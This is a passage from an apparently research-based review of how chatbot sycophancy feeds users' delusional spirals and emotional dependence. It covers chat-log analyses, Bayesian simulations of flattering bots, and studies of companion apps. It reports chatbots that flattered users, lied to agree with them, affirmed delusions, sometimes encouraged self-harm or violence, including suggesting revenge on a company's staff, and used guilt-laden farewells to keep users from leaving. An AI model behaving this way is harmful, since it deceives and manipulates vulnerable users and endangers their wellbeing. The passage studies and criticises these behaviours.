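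Moore and colleagues also examined whether such messages go with longer conversations. For each code they fitted this formula:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (share of conversation completed) + error

"Code present" is 1 if the message has the code and 0 if not. e^β₁ is the number of messages still to come after a message with the code, divided by the number after one without it, at the same relative point in the conversation. This ratio was above 2 for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it. Claims of sentience and of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations.

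The ratio mostly shows that declarations of love turn up in long conversations. It can't establish that affection keeps people talking, because halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages there are 500 to come, and halfway through one of 20 there are 10, whatever the message at the midpoint says. Moore and colleagues allow both that the declarations might prolong the conversation and that people who talk to a chatbot for days might become fond of it.

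If affection prolongs the conversation, it weakens the user's ability to stop. One user realized that the chatbot was "just an AI" and might have lied, but stayed, reasoning that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

### Replies to thoughts of suicide and violence

Two of the researchers read every message the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, because these messages are sensitive. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others.

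After the messages about suicide, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain within the next three messages in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging it in 33.3%. The summary also gives 33.3% for encouragement, but one passage of the preprint gives 17%, which appears to be the discouragement rate used by mistake.

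The researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the model's labels for the chatbot's replies. When people labelled a sample, they confirmed only three of ten matches for encouraging violence and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. Matches that directly follow a user's violent message are probably more reliable than others, but "a third" is still a rough estimate. It also comes from few people, since only two users wrote five or more of the violent messages.

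The worst examples don't depend on these rates. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. Almost anyone would have objected to this reply, whatever they knew about AI. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

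### A loop between user and chatbot

*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, typically because one has passed it on to the other. *Technological folie à deux*, published in Nature Mental Health in 2026, applies the idea to chatbots. A user mentions an odd idea, and the chatbot, which tends to agree and play along, affirms it. The user becomes more confident and states the idea more strongly in the next message, which gives the chatbot a stronger claim to affirm. This loop can start without either side writing anything extreme. A mathematical model suggests that even a perfectly rational user could end up in it.

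Delusions have long involved technology. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, in some cases through invisible wires. Radio and television later featured in similar delusions. Unlike a broadcast, which stays the same whatever the listener believes, a chatbot's next reply depends on what the user has just written.

The rival explanation is that the chatbot only echoes users, whose beliefs would have grown in the same way without it. Mehta and colleagues tested the two accounts on the logs of the same 19 users. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages that came before it:

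log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the speaker's starting level. One z is the influence of the speaker's own earlier messages, and the other is the influence of the other party's. Each z jumps when a delusional message arrives, then fades by a fixed proportion every turn. Each β sets how strongly that influence counts. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded, their effects add up.

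When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. With 390,000 messages, even a modest effect would be statistically significant, so the sizes of the four influences are more informative. The half-life in the table is the number of turns it takes for a message's effect to fall by half.

| Influence | Immediate strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
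|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier replies also affected its later ones, and this accumulated influence was by far the largest. An influence of 1.09 roughly triples the odds that a reply will endorse a delusion.

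This fits how language models work, because the text a model continues includes its own previous replies. After 200 replies that treat chronoarithmics as real, the most plausible continuation is another reply that does the same. It would also explain why Brooks's reality checks failed, since each time he asked, the chatbot's input was already full of its own assurances. Even without flattery, a chatbot could sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it had already written.

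Mehta and colleagues stress that the analysis does not prove cause and effect. It shows that delusional chatbot messages help predict later delusional messages from the user. Some of that would happen anyway, because two parties discussing a theory will both keep mentioning it until the subject changes. The labels come from the same imperfect coding by a model, and the analysis does not cover what happens when a chatbot contradicts the user. An experiment could give stronger evidence about cause and effect, but researchers would have to deliberately encourage people's delusions.

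### Doubts from relatives and doctors

The logs record only the conversations themselves. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from an online community who said they had been through a delusional spiral. Many had begun with practical tasks, such as work or writing, then moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on ambitious theories. The chatbot sometimes became an "intellectual authority" for them. Some then contacted outsiders, publicised their work or tried to patent it. They also lost sleep and money, and their relationships suffered.

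Many of these users had people nearby who could have been the detached reader. Yet Yang and colleagues' poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, reports as a recurring theme that users rejected concerns from family members and others. By then, a relative's objection had to outweigh weeks of detailed agreement from the chatbot. One participant tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, which repeats Brooks's mistake of checking the conversation from inside it.

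The interviews shouldn't count as separate confirmation of the chat logs. Moore and colleagues say that many of the same people took part in both studies, and those interviewed were looking back on something they had already come to see as harmful. People who still hold their delusional beliefs are unlikely to join a support group for people who have had delusions.

Doctors have examined a few cases directly. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report on a woman with no history of psychosis but several risk factors. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After heavy chatbot use and several days without sleep, she became convinced that he had left a digital version of himself and that the chatbot could help her reach it. UCSF quotes what the chatbot told her about the way back to him: "It's just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm."

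Her doctors could read the chat log. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, the chatbot's replies became increasingly affirming over a single night, and it told her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something". The conversation continued until she was hospitalized, and her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication.

Three months later the psychosis returned, and she was briefly hospitalized again. She had stopped taking the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively. Because these factors overlapped, the case can't show how much each one contributed. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her treatment, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

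Jutla also wrote to the journal that had published the case. In his letter, *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, he objects to making users responsible for understanding the technology better, and blames the way companies present these products as "AI". Yang and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a simple message about what chatbots are could be one safeguard for everybody. Brooks's case gives Jutla's objection some support, because a warning that chatbots can be wrong would have prompted Brooks to check, and he had already checked more than 50 times.

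## Why careful reasoning does not fully protect a reader

Brooks took his doubts back to the chatbot that had misled him, which a more careful reader might not have done. To find out how much care could help, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who made no errors of reasoning in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. She followed Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how much new evidence should change a belief, and never got tired, forgot anything or engaged in wishful thinking. In some of the simulated conversations, she still became almost certain of something false.

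A simulation can establish whether flattery can mislead a reader who has no psychological weakness to exploit, but not what happened to Brooks.

### One round of conversation

The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are dangerous or safe. The variable H is 0 if they are dangerous and 1 if they are safe. In the simulations H is always 1, but neither the user nor the bot knows this. Before round t, the user assigns each claim a probability, and these probabilities make up the user's belief, p_user(H).

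Each round has four steps. First, the user voices an opinion, H*, such as "I'm having doubts about the flu shot". The model picks this opinion at random based on her belief, so if she gives the false claim a probability of 30%, she has a 30% chance of voicing it.

The bot then privately collects k facts, D₁ to D_k, which Chandra and colleagues compare to the day's headlines. A fact has the value 1 if it favours the true claim and 0 if it favours the false one. Most facts favour the true claim, but even a safe vaccine occasionally leads to a headline about an allergic reaction.

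In the third step the bot chooses a message, ρ, which names one of the facts and gives a value for it. With probability π it chooses the message that most raises the user's belief in the opinion she just voiced. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. So π measures sycophancy, from 0 for a bot that never flatters to 1 for a bot that always does. A lying bot may misreport a fact to flatter the user, while a truthful bot can only choose which of the facts it found to report.

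Finally, the user updates her belief:

new p_user(H) ∝ p′(ρ | H) × old p_user(H)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the two results are scaled to add up to 1. The term p′(ρ | H) is how likely she thinks this message would be if H were the true state, which depends on what she assumes about the bot. An unaware user assumes π is 0. An informed user knows the bot may flatter her but not how often, so she starts by treating every π from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises that estimate as she goes.

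The bot only validates what she has just said, without trying to convince her of either claim. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds.

### Twelve confirmations from undecided to certain

In the paper's settings, the user starts undecided, at 50%. The bot finds two facts a round, and each favours the truth with probability 3/5. The figures in the rest of this part are calculated from these settings, not taken from the simulations.

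A fact that favours the false claim has a 3/5 chance of turning up if that claim is right and a 2/5 chance if it is wrong. An unaware user therefore multiplies her odds on the false claim by 1.5 for each such fact and divides them by 1.5 for each fact that favours the true claim. To be 99% sure of the false claim, she needs odds of 99 to 1. If she starts at even odds, seeing eleven more facts for the false claim than for the true one brings her to 86 to 1, and a twelfth brings her to 130 to 1.

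An impartial bot will rarely bring her to that point. It reports a fact that supports the true claim in 60% of rounds, so the false claim has a 0.8% chance of ever getting 12 facts ahead.

A flattering bot that states only true facts can still support a reader's false view in 64% of rounds, because both facts favour the truth in only 36% (3/5 × 3/5). When the reader voices the true view, the bot can support her in 84% of rounds.

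Suppose this bot always flatters (π = 1), and call the user's belief in the false claim q. Count each fact for the false claim as one step forwards and each fact for the true claim as one step back. When she voices the false claim she moves forwards by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 steps on average, and when she voices the true one she moves back by 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 steps. Her average movement per round is

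0.28q − 0.68(1 − q)

which is zero when q is about 71%. Below that point the average round brings her back towards the truth. Above it, the average round pushes her further into the false view, and the push grows as she becomes surer, because she voices the false claim more often.

The reader sees only true facts. She starts below the tipping point, but three more facts for the false claim than against it are enough to carry her past it, to 77% confidence in the claim. If the conversation could go on forever, she would have about a 15% chance of reaching 99%. Within 100 rounds, the chance is somewhat lower.

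The tipping point depends on how often the bot flatters and whether it lies:

| π | Tipping point with a lying bot | Tipping point with a truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | none |
| 0.5 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 54% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |

"None" means the average round always favours the truth, so only a run of bad luck can take her to 99%. As a rough guide to real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models of the time.

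### Lying and truthful bots

Chandra and colleagues tested both kinds of bot with both kinds of user, running 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They compared the share of conversations that ended in a spiral with the share for a bot that never flatters.

| Bot | User | Share of conversations with a spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Unaware | Higher than without flattery from π = 0.1 upwards, reaching 50% at π = 1 |
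| Truthful | Unaware | Lower than with a lying bot, but still raised from π = 0.1 upwards |
| Lying | Informed | Much lower than for unaware users; raised from π = 0.1 to 0.5, declining from 0.6 |
| Truthful | Informed | Lower than for unaware users; raised from π = 0.2 upwards and growing with π |

In the first row, 50% of users become certain of something false because a lying bot that always flatters gives them no information about vaccines. Whichever opinion a user happens to voice early on grows into certainty, and the other half become certain of the truth in the same way.

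To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's stated opinion. This bot also caused spirals, but among unaware users, the bot that lied to flatter them caused more at every π above 0. Random falsehoods don't follow the user's opinion, so they don't build on each other in the same way.

The starting belief of 50% matters more than the paper's emphasis suggests. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals but leaves the pattern across conditions unchanged. With the truthful bot that always flatters, lowering an unaware user's initial belief in the false claim from 50% to 1% reduces her calculated chance of a spiral from about 15% to less than one in a million, because she would nearly always voice the true claim and the bot would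 nearly always confirm it.

The model therefore explains how a flattering bot can make an undecided person certain, but not how Brooks began to take a levitation beam seriously. Real chatbots may start such beliefs because they add their own ideas and praise, which the simulated bot can't do. Moore and colleagues quote a chatbot that described a user's idea as the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

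### Why informed users are still at risk

An informed user can detect flattery because the bot's facts change to match the opinion she voices. If she voices the two claims equally often, an impartial bot supports her in half the rounds, while a lying bot with π = 1 supports her in every round. An impartial bot would support her ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. She soon concludes that the bot's facts are uninformative and ignores them, so her belief stays near 50%.

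When a bot is moderately sycophantic, an informed user correctly concludes that its messages are still partly informative. If she knows that a lying bot has a sycophancy level (π) of 0.5, a message agreeing with her false opinion should still multiply the odds she gives that opinion by 1.14. She is right to give the message some weight, but a long enough run of such messages can shift her toward the false opinion. This is why lying bots fooled informed users most at moderate levels of sycophancy.

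Truthful bots fooled informed users more than lying bots did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting among true facts is harder to detect than lying, and their settings support this. Even when it always tries to please the user (π = 1), a truthful bot supports an evenly divided user in only 74% of rounds, because it sometimes has no fact that would please her. These regular disagreements make it look more independent than it is.

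A second difficulty would remain even if she knew for certain that π was 1. A true fact in favour of the false claim is still evidence, so she should not ignore it, but it should multiply her odds by 1.31 instead of 1.5. The correction has to come mainly from the rounds in which the bot contradicts her. A contradiction means that both facts went against her, so it should count for more than an ordinary fact and divide her odds by 2.25. A human reader who has learned to dismiss a chatbot's praise may not have learned to take its rare objections that seriously.

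For an ideal reasoner, the remaining danger is small on average. When she is 99% sure, she is wrong at most one time in 100, as long as her assumptions match the bots she meets. If she starts with even odds, this limits her chance of a spiral to about 1%, averaged over all the values of π she thought possible. Her chance can be higher at particular values, and real chatbots may cluster around one of those values. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increases they found are small, but they respond by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

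### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists had already shown that knowing a persuader's strategy does not cancel its effect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a rational judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone without evidence and convict the guilty 30% with perfect evidence.

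The prosecutor must report honestly whatever his investigation finds, but he can choose the investigation. Out of 100 defendants, the one he chooses incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each defendant it incriminates has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

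Chandra and colleagues present their informed user as a similar case. The truthful bot is most like the prosecutor, who also isn't allowed to lie. But the prosecutor wants the same verdict in every trial, while the bot supports whichever view the user expresses.

The judge is also much easier to persuade, because she convicts once she thinks guilt is 50% likely. If she needed to be 99% sure, the prosecutor's best investigation would lead her to convict about 0.3 innocent people per 100 defendants instead of 30. Awareness therefore protects a reader less when she needs less certainty to act. Someone might cancel a vaccination because she thinks it is 60% likely to be dangerous. For decisions like that, an informed reader is more vulnerable than the low rate of full spirals suggests.

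### Sources, friends and a way out

The simulated user reads only the chatbot's messages, knows no one and never leaves the conversation, so it lacks ways of correcting itself that real users have.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add evidence from the internet. With the letters slightly changed, their equation is

rate of change of x = a·x − Θ(x) − w·μ + noise

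Here x measures the user's leaning, positive towards the false belief and negative towards the true one. Θ(x) is the pull towards the belief she would hold without a chatbot. The strength of the flattery, a, is how much the bot echoes her times how much she enjoys it. The last term before the noise is the weight she gives to cited evidence, w, times how genuine that evidence is, μ.

When a is small, an unbiased user returns to being undecided. Once a passes a threshold, she ends up firmly believing one side or the other. If that belief is false, strong, genuine evidence can then pull her out of it.

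This evidence still reaches her through the bot, so the model is more a test of better sources than of independent ones. If the bot picks sources to suit her, μ becomes −b·x, where b is how strongly it does so, and the evidence term becomes +w·b·x. The evidence then has the same effect as more flattery, and the more she trusts citations, the worse her position gets. Users who bring their own evidence may face a similar problem, because chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied sometimes dismissed it.

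Ghosh and colleagues suggest a way to detect a flattering bot. The user starts several separate conversations from an undecided position and leans slightly toward a different side in each. A bot that finds support for every leaning is probably following her. Unlike the simulated user, she can leave one conversation and start another, much as Brooks did when he took his theory to Gemini.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same three researchers, simulates a network of people who each talk to a flattering chatbot and also drift towards the views of the people they know. Contact with equally misled friends did not correct the false belief. The network recovered when a small number of well-connected people turned towards the facts and resisted the pressure to conform. If these people start out misled themselves and resources are limited, it can be better to have a few very well-connected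 people who change their minds quickly than many who change slowly.

The result assumes that everyone else listens to them, but interviews by Yang and colleagues showed that people in the middle of a spiral often don't. Both network and evidence models are also purely theoretical, with values the researchers chose.

Ending a conversation early would help a good deal. With the settings Chandra and colleagues used, an unaware user needs at least 12 rounds to go from 50% to 99% confidence. Half the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs had at most 14 messages, or about seven rounds. But a user carries her belief into the next conversation, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes her more inclined to have one.

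### Human vigilance

Few people trust anyone as completely as the unaware user trusts the bot. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and without these mechanisms they would be exploited so easily that communication would not be worthwhile. On this account, readers judge both the source and the content, and lower their trust when something seems wrong.

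Chandra and colleagues conclude that spirals should not be attributed to insufficient vigilance. Their results only partly support this, because a lack of vigilance made spirals much more likely in their model. Informed users spiralled far less often than unaware ones for every value of π, although even perfect vigilance did not bring the rate down to that of an impartial bot.

Sperber and his co-authors see the main danger less in other people's incompetence than in their interests and honesty, because a speaker can often gain by deceiving a listener. A reader watching for such motives will be wary of a salesman, but she may not be wary of a chatbot that agrees with her about vaccines, because it has no obvious stake in the subject and she can't see the training that made it agreeable.

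People tend to look for arguments for what they already believe. Hugo Mercier suggests in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* that this makes reasoning hazardous for a person alone but useful in an argument, where each side makes its own case and tests the other's. A sycophantic chatbot gives the user the feeling of a discussion, but she is still reasoning alone because it supports her case instead of testing it.

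An experiment with 504 people supports the same conclusion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Of those who received random examples, 29.5% found it, compared with 14.1% of those whose chatbot was instructed to disconfirm their guess, 8.4% of those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm it, and 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT model with neither instruction. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could be due to chance, but participants using the ordinary model did significantly worse than those using the disconfirming one. Examples chosen to fit a guess can all be correct without testing whether the guess is right.

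### People who notice the flattery

Whether readers detect flattery seems to depend largely on how it sounds. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots came round to the participant's opinion and two kept presenting both sides. One of each pair also praised the participant, while the other used a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

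| Tone | Adopts the user's opinion | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praising | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants were suspicious when the chatbot both agreed with them and praised them. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. When the chatbot agreed without praise, participants found it more authentic than when it gave balanced responses. One participant in that group noticed that the bot agreed with him and attributed this to his own arguments: "I think I was making good points". Like the unaware user in the simulations, he took the agreement as evidence that he was right.

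These differences are modest, and participants rated the praising chatbots as only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). The conversations also did not significantly change opinions about self-driving cars overall. Among participants who already leaned one way, 72.9% of those who used the neutral, agreeing chatbot kept or strengthened their opinion, compared with 57.1% of those who used the neutral, balanced one. But the average shift was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots, so it is doubtful that agreement strengthened anyone's view.

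Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 young adults, aged 29 or younger, who used chatbots regularly. Participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 situations, and the interviewers asked whether anything felt manipulative. Thirty-one noticed unrequested product recommendations, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Fewer people would probably notice in an ordinary chat, without that question or a neutral reply for comparison. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly were not clearly better at noticing manipulation.

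Shi and colleagues found that most participants resisted manipulation once they had recognised it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Chandra and colleagues quote a participant from this line of research who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The informed user in their model wants only the truth, so the model leaves out readers who see the flattery and like it.

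*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) offers the clearest case of people discounting flattery. In the study, 100 participants answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version built to agree with whatever they answered. Participants had to consult the model on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Of those given standard ChatGPT, 94% used the model and followed it throughout, compared with 58% of those given the flattering version.

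Carro found a drop in trust, but participants in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering model more. Flattery may be easier to recognize when a question has a definite answer than when the user wants support in a quarrel. Carro also acknowledges that her flattering version exaggerated its agreement, and half her participants learned the correct answer after each question. Among users of that version, reported trust fell significantly only for those who learned the answers.

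Among the half who weren't told, 16 people followed the flattering model on all three questions. Fifteen of them described its replies as unreliable or inaccurate, and twelve gave its habit of agreeing as the reason. They seem to have noticed the flattery and given in to it anyway, but they may simply have ignored the model. It repeated each person's own first answer, so anyone who kept to that answer would have seemed to follow it.

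That reading fits the real spirals less well. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy during his spiral. Eugene Torres, an accountant who had come to believe he was trapped in a false universe, came to suspect the same of his, but both men carried on.

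## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or is hard to give up. Some users, unlike Brooks and Torres, never believe anything false about a chatbot but still find it hard to stop talking to it.

A person can use a chatbot often, enjoy it, or knowingly choose it as a companion, as Ayrin seems to have done with Leo, without depending on it. A programmer may consult one all day and not miss it at weekends. To judge whether Ayrin was dependent, it would matter whether Leo replaced other people and whether she could stop if she wanted to. A strong habit can also form without affection. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion (a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner) or playing word games. Four weeks after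 the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Clinical terms such as "attachment" and "addiction" may overstate people's emotional dependence on chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies. The reviewers found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but did not find that these bonds amount to attachment in the psychological sense or to a behavioural addiction. Relying on a chatbot can still be painful. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else".

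### A companion that is always there

At a Harvard Law School panel, the moderator, Meg Marco, pointed out that chatbots don't say no and don't grow tired of the user. Someone who is upset at three in the morning can get a kind answer from a chatbot at once, when a friend may be asleep or have troubles of their own.

Talayeh Aledavood of Aalto University in Finland, who studied users of the companion app Replika, suggests in Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества* that a chatbot's constant support makes human relationships seem messy, unpredictable and demanding by comparison. Over time, she says, the user stops reaching out to people.

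Many people see a chatbot as a companion even though companionship isn't their main reason for using it. In a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, half described the chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).

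### Memory and affection

A chatbot seems more like a friend when it remembers to ask how yesterday's job interview went. Companion apps usually combine memory with expressions of affection, which makes it hard to tell which one creates the bond. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used random assignment to separate the effects of memory and affection. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

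They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and controlled its warmth with a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity while it writes:

steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1 it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. Users can't easily override the vector by asking the model to behave differently, as they can with a written instruction.

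For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could look up their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

Most measures of liking and attachment stayed the same whether or not the model had memory, although participants noticed the difference. They rated the model's memory at 83.6 out of 100 when it had one and 33.0 when it had none. One reason may be that a warm manner already gives an impression of memory. Among people whose model remembered nothing, the warm versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised. Four weeks of short chats may also give a model little worth remembering.

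Warmth had clearer effects. The table compares versions with λ above 0 to versions with λ below 0, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
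| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Kirk and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure something gives, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two normally rise and fall together, but in dependence people can want something more while liking it less. Researchers can therefore measure the difference between enjoying a chatbot and depending on it.

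The evidence for such a split between liking and wanting is suggestive. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people may feel some sadness at the end of almost anything they have done every day for a month. The researchers also grouped participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, and 23% wanted the model more while liking it less. If everyone's ratings had drifted at random, each of the four possible combinations would have contained about a quarter of participants, so the 23% isn't a rate of dependence.

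The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed rising wanting and falling liking. When the warm model also discussed personal matters, there was one more for every 11 people, compared with those who got a cold model that didn't discuss personal matters.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, so politeness towards machines probably doesn't explain all the goodbyes. But people who talked to warm models were no more likely on average to say goodbye than people who talked to cold ones.

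People became most attached to Llama at λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put them off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other models on the same scale and found that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28, which is more than halfway from Llama's normal manner (λ = 0) to λ = 0.5.

The warm models' advantage was largest in the first session, so a developer who collects ratings after single conversations would measure the appeal of warmth at its peak. The ratings would not show that this appeal fades while people still want more.

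### Pressure at the moment of leaving

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot one more chance to reply. Makers of companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they profit when users stay longer.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says they are leaving. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something.

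Researchers found tactics to keep users from leaving in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The study's headline figure of 37% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon.

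De Freitas and colleagues regard such replies as part of the apps' default behaviour, since they appeared after only four exchanges. That doesn't show that anyone designed them. A model playing a possessive lover may produce clingy replies because lovers in fiction talk that way, but if those replies lengthen sessions, the company has little reason to correct them.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Once it replied, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

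| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Wants to say one more thing before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer to a question | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

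The paper's summary describes an increase of up to 14 times. The averages in the table show that the most effective reply multiplied messages by about 16 and time by about six, or 82 extra seconds. Curiosity explained the effect of the promised "one more thing", and anger explained part of the extra messages after the other replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many participants stayed polite, and one offered to reconnect that evening after the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

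These participants had used the chatbot for 15 minutes, and the researchers told them when to say goodbye. They resemble the detached reader of the substitution test, yet the replies still delayed them, so the test could miss this kind of pressure. The experiment can't show whether "I exist solely for you" has a stronger effect after a year of daily conversation. In a further experiment, the manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it.

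### Relief from loneliness

The strongest argument for companion chatbots is that lonely people feel better after using them. De Freitas found this in earlier work, and feeling heard seemed to account for the relief. Moen (2026) summarises experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. An app maker published this summary, titled *do ai companions make loneliness worse*.

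A British team that analysed five studies with 1,447 people in the UK and the US similarly found that loneliness fell when users perceived the chatbot as attentive, according to 24.kg's *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества*. These users felt that they belonged and deserved attention. The benefit was greatest during temporary upheavals, such as moving house or trouble at work.

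SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues split nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups. One group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another chatted daily with a supportive AI companion, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely than the journal group.

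Both sets of results may be right if the relief is real but short-lived. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. At the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. People who had discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

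An hour's relief from a chatbot is still worth having for someone with nobody to call that night. The student trial shows that a willing stranger would help more, but one may not be available.

Relief and dependence can also occur together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", users of companion chatbots who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Researchers who asked only whether a chatbot helps would count these users as successes.

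### Assigned use and self-chosen use

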